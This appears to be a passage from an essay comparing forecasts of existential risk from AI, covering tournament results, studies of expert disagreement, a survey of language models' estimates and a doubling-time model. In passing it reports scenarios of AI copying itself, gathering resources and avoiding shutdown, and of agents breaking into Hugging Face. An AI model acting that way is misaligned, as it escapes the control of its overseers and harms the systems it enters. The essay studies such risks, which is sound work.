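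In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that people should not give such numbers. Gold says the public takes "10%" from an AI company's head of alignment science as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

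Gold is right that the numbers sound more scientific than they are, but words can be even vaguer, as with Anthropic's "low" risk. Numbers at least show how far apart people are. Yann LeCun said that any estimate was a wild guess, but that AI doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence, puts the probability of AI doom at 99.99%.

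### How the forecasts of AI progress fared

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
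| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. AI researchers seem to have made the same mistake about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. Three years later, Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

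The 2026 panel may be too cautious as well. The experts' median forecast was that the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, which weakens the evidence that the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction is also too low. The experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters across all the subjects, and both groups expected too much of green technology. Individual forecasters were also less accurate than predictions that simply assumed no change or continued existing trends.

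A survey after the tournament gives a better idea of how much underestimating the speed of AI progress matters. The superforecasters who took part had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When the organisers told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters' only mistake was to expect powerful AI too late, correcting it might multiply their estimate by four or five, but the experts' would still be six times higher. Most of the gap therefore came from disagreement about what powerful AI would do, which benchmark scores cannot settle.

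More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Why forecasters disagree

After four months of argument, the two sides in the tournament were still far apart, though the organisers had hoped they would persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with a smaller group of 22 superforecasters and experts, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. It had them discuss the subject intensively and look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds.

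The worried group and the sceptics barely changed their forecasts. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Of the questions they identified, the one whose answer would have narrowed this gap most was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap.

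The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the longer term. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome connected with AI at about 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. Many of the sceptics thought AI could do harm, but they expected the world to change slowly and people to have plenty of time to respond. "Not for decades" depends on the same assumption.

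Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. In the study, first released in December 2025, they used language models to list the premises behind each opinion about AI that guests had expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast, including premises the speaker had left unstated. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair contradicted each other.

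The researchers found 7,526 pairs of arguments whose conclusions about existential risk could not both be true. About 40% of the basic disagreements in these pairs were over causes and effects, such as whether good AI systems could contain a bad one. Another 26% were over forecasts, 19% over facts about the present, and only 11% over values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable and broadly agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

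Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and they may have reasons they do not give in an interview. The language models may also have misread some arguments, although two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Still, it is encouraging that two such different methods gave much the same answer. If the dispute were about values, incidents and experiments would be unlikely to settle it.

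*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many machine learning experts know little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Learning about those ideas may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about them. The survey fits a wider split between experts who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that they can't. Most of the history of engineering supports the first view, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face fit the second better.

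### What 241 language models answered

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' survey question. The models' median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from zero to 70% for the human researchers.

The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the published surveys, so they are likely to share the same errors. Averaging does not remove shared errors, so the models' close agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be. With independent experts, the random error in the average would be only about 0.3 percentage points (the standard deviation of 4.6 divided by √241). The models' estimate of 10% lies between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%,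 about where one would expect a summary of human opinion to fall.

Kauk reaches the same view. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and more reasoning time hardly changed their estimates. The study therefore adds no independent evidence about the risk. It does show that a person who asks several chatbots will probably get the same opinion from each.

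More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Kauk suggests testing whether such patterns persist in models whose training leaves out the published estimates. When the models had to choose the most likely cause of a catastrophe, 88% of their answers were loss of control and only 1% were organisational failures. This would count against the human-error claim if the answers reflected anything beyond what people have written on the subject.

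### When AI would overtake human error

To see what the claim about decades depends on, suppose for illustration that human error has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that the yearly chance from AI starts at 0.001%. The first number is within the range of estimates for accidental nuclear war, and the second is close to the yearly rate implied by the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

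Human error starts out 100 times as dangerous. If AI's yearly risk doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years it is 0.001% × 2^(*t*/*d*). It catches up when 2^(*t*/*d*) = 100, so:

*t* = *d* × log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 × *d*

But the claim is about the danger over the whole period, so the total risk since the start also matters. AI takes longer to catch up on that measure because human error poses more of the risk early on.

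| AI's yearly risk doubles every | AI's yearly risk overtakes after | AI's total risk overtakes after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 9 years |
| 2 years | 13 years | 19 years |
| 5 years | 33 years | 47 years |
| 10 years | 66 years | 93 years |

The judgement that AI is now a hundred times less dangerous than human error cannot by itself support a claim about decades. Starting from that judgement, the sceptic's claim holds for more than three decades if the doubling time is five years, but fails before 2036 if it is one year, even on the more generous measure.

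The starting numbers matter less, at least if growth is fast. If AI's present risk were ten times lower than assumed, the risk would have to double another 3.3 times before the crossing. That would delay the crossing by about three years if the risk doubled every year, but by about 17 years if it doubled every five years.

The same method can turn some of the forecasts into growth rates. AI risk would have to double about every nine months to produce Coxon's 10% within ten years, starting from 0.001%. The superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group in the tournament, also expected the risk to grow. Their medians for extinction imply an average yearly risk of about 0.00001% up to 2030, 0.0015% from then to 2050 and 0.007% after that, so the risk doubles roughly every two years at first and every 16 years later.

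Nobody has measured how fast the risk is growing. METR's time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, but a system that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. The risk might stay close to zero until AI reaches some level of ability and then jump, in which case no doubling time would describe it well.

Steady doubling also cannot last. At one doubling a year, a risk of 0.001% would reach 100% in under 17 years, so growth has to slow at some point. If the risk from AI levels off below 0.1%, it never overtakes the risk from human error. A shortage of chips, electricity or money could keep it below that level by slowing progress. Better training methods, limits on what agents can access, or an agreement that companies actually keep could also hold it there. If Irving is right that the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, people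 still have a good deal of influence over how far the risk rises.

Other developments could make it steeper. A rival might steal the best models, or companies might give agents more access because they seem reliable. Above all, AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) points out that people disagree about how much automated research would change the world, even given the same measurements of what AI can do. Forecasts also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks a group of public forecasters, only one of whom moved to an earlier date during 2025, but between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

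The risk from human error will not stay at 0.1% either. Arms control or safer laboratories could lower it, and AI could raise it. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that, according to 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. If AI doubled the risk from human error, the calculation would show AI risk overtaking it one doubling later. Human error would then seem to remain the greater danger for longer because AI had increased it.
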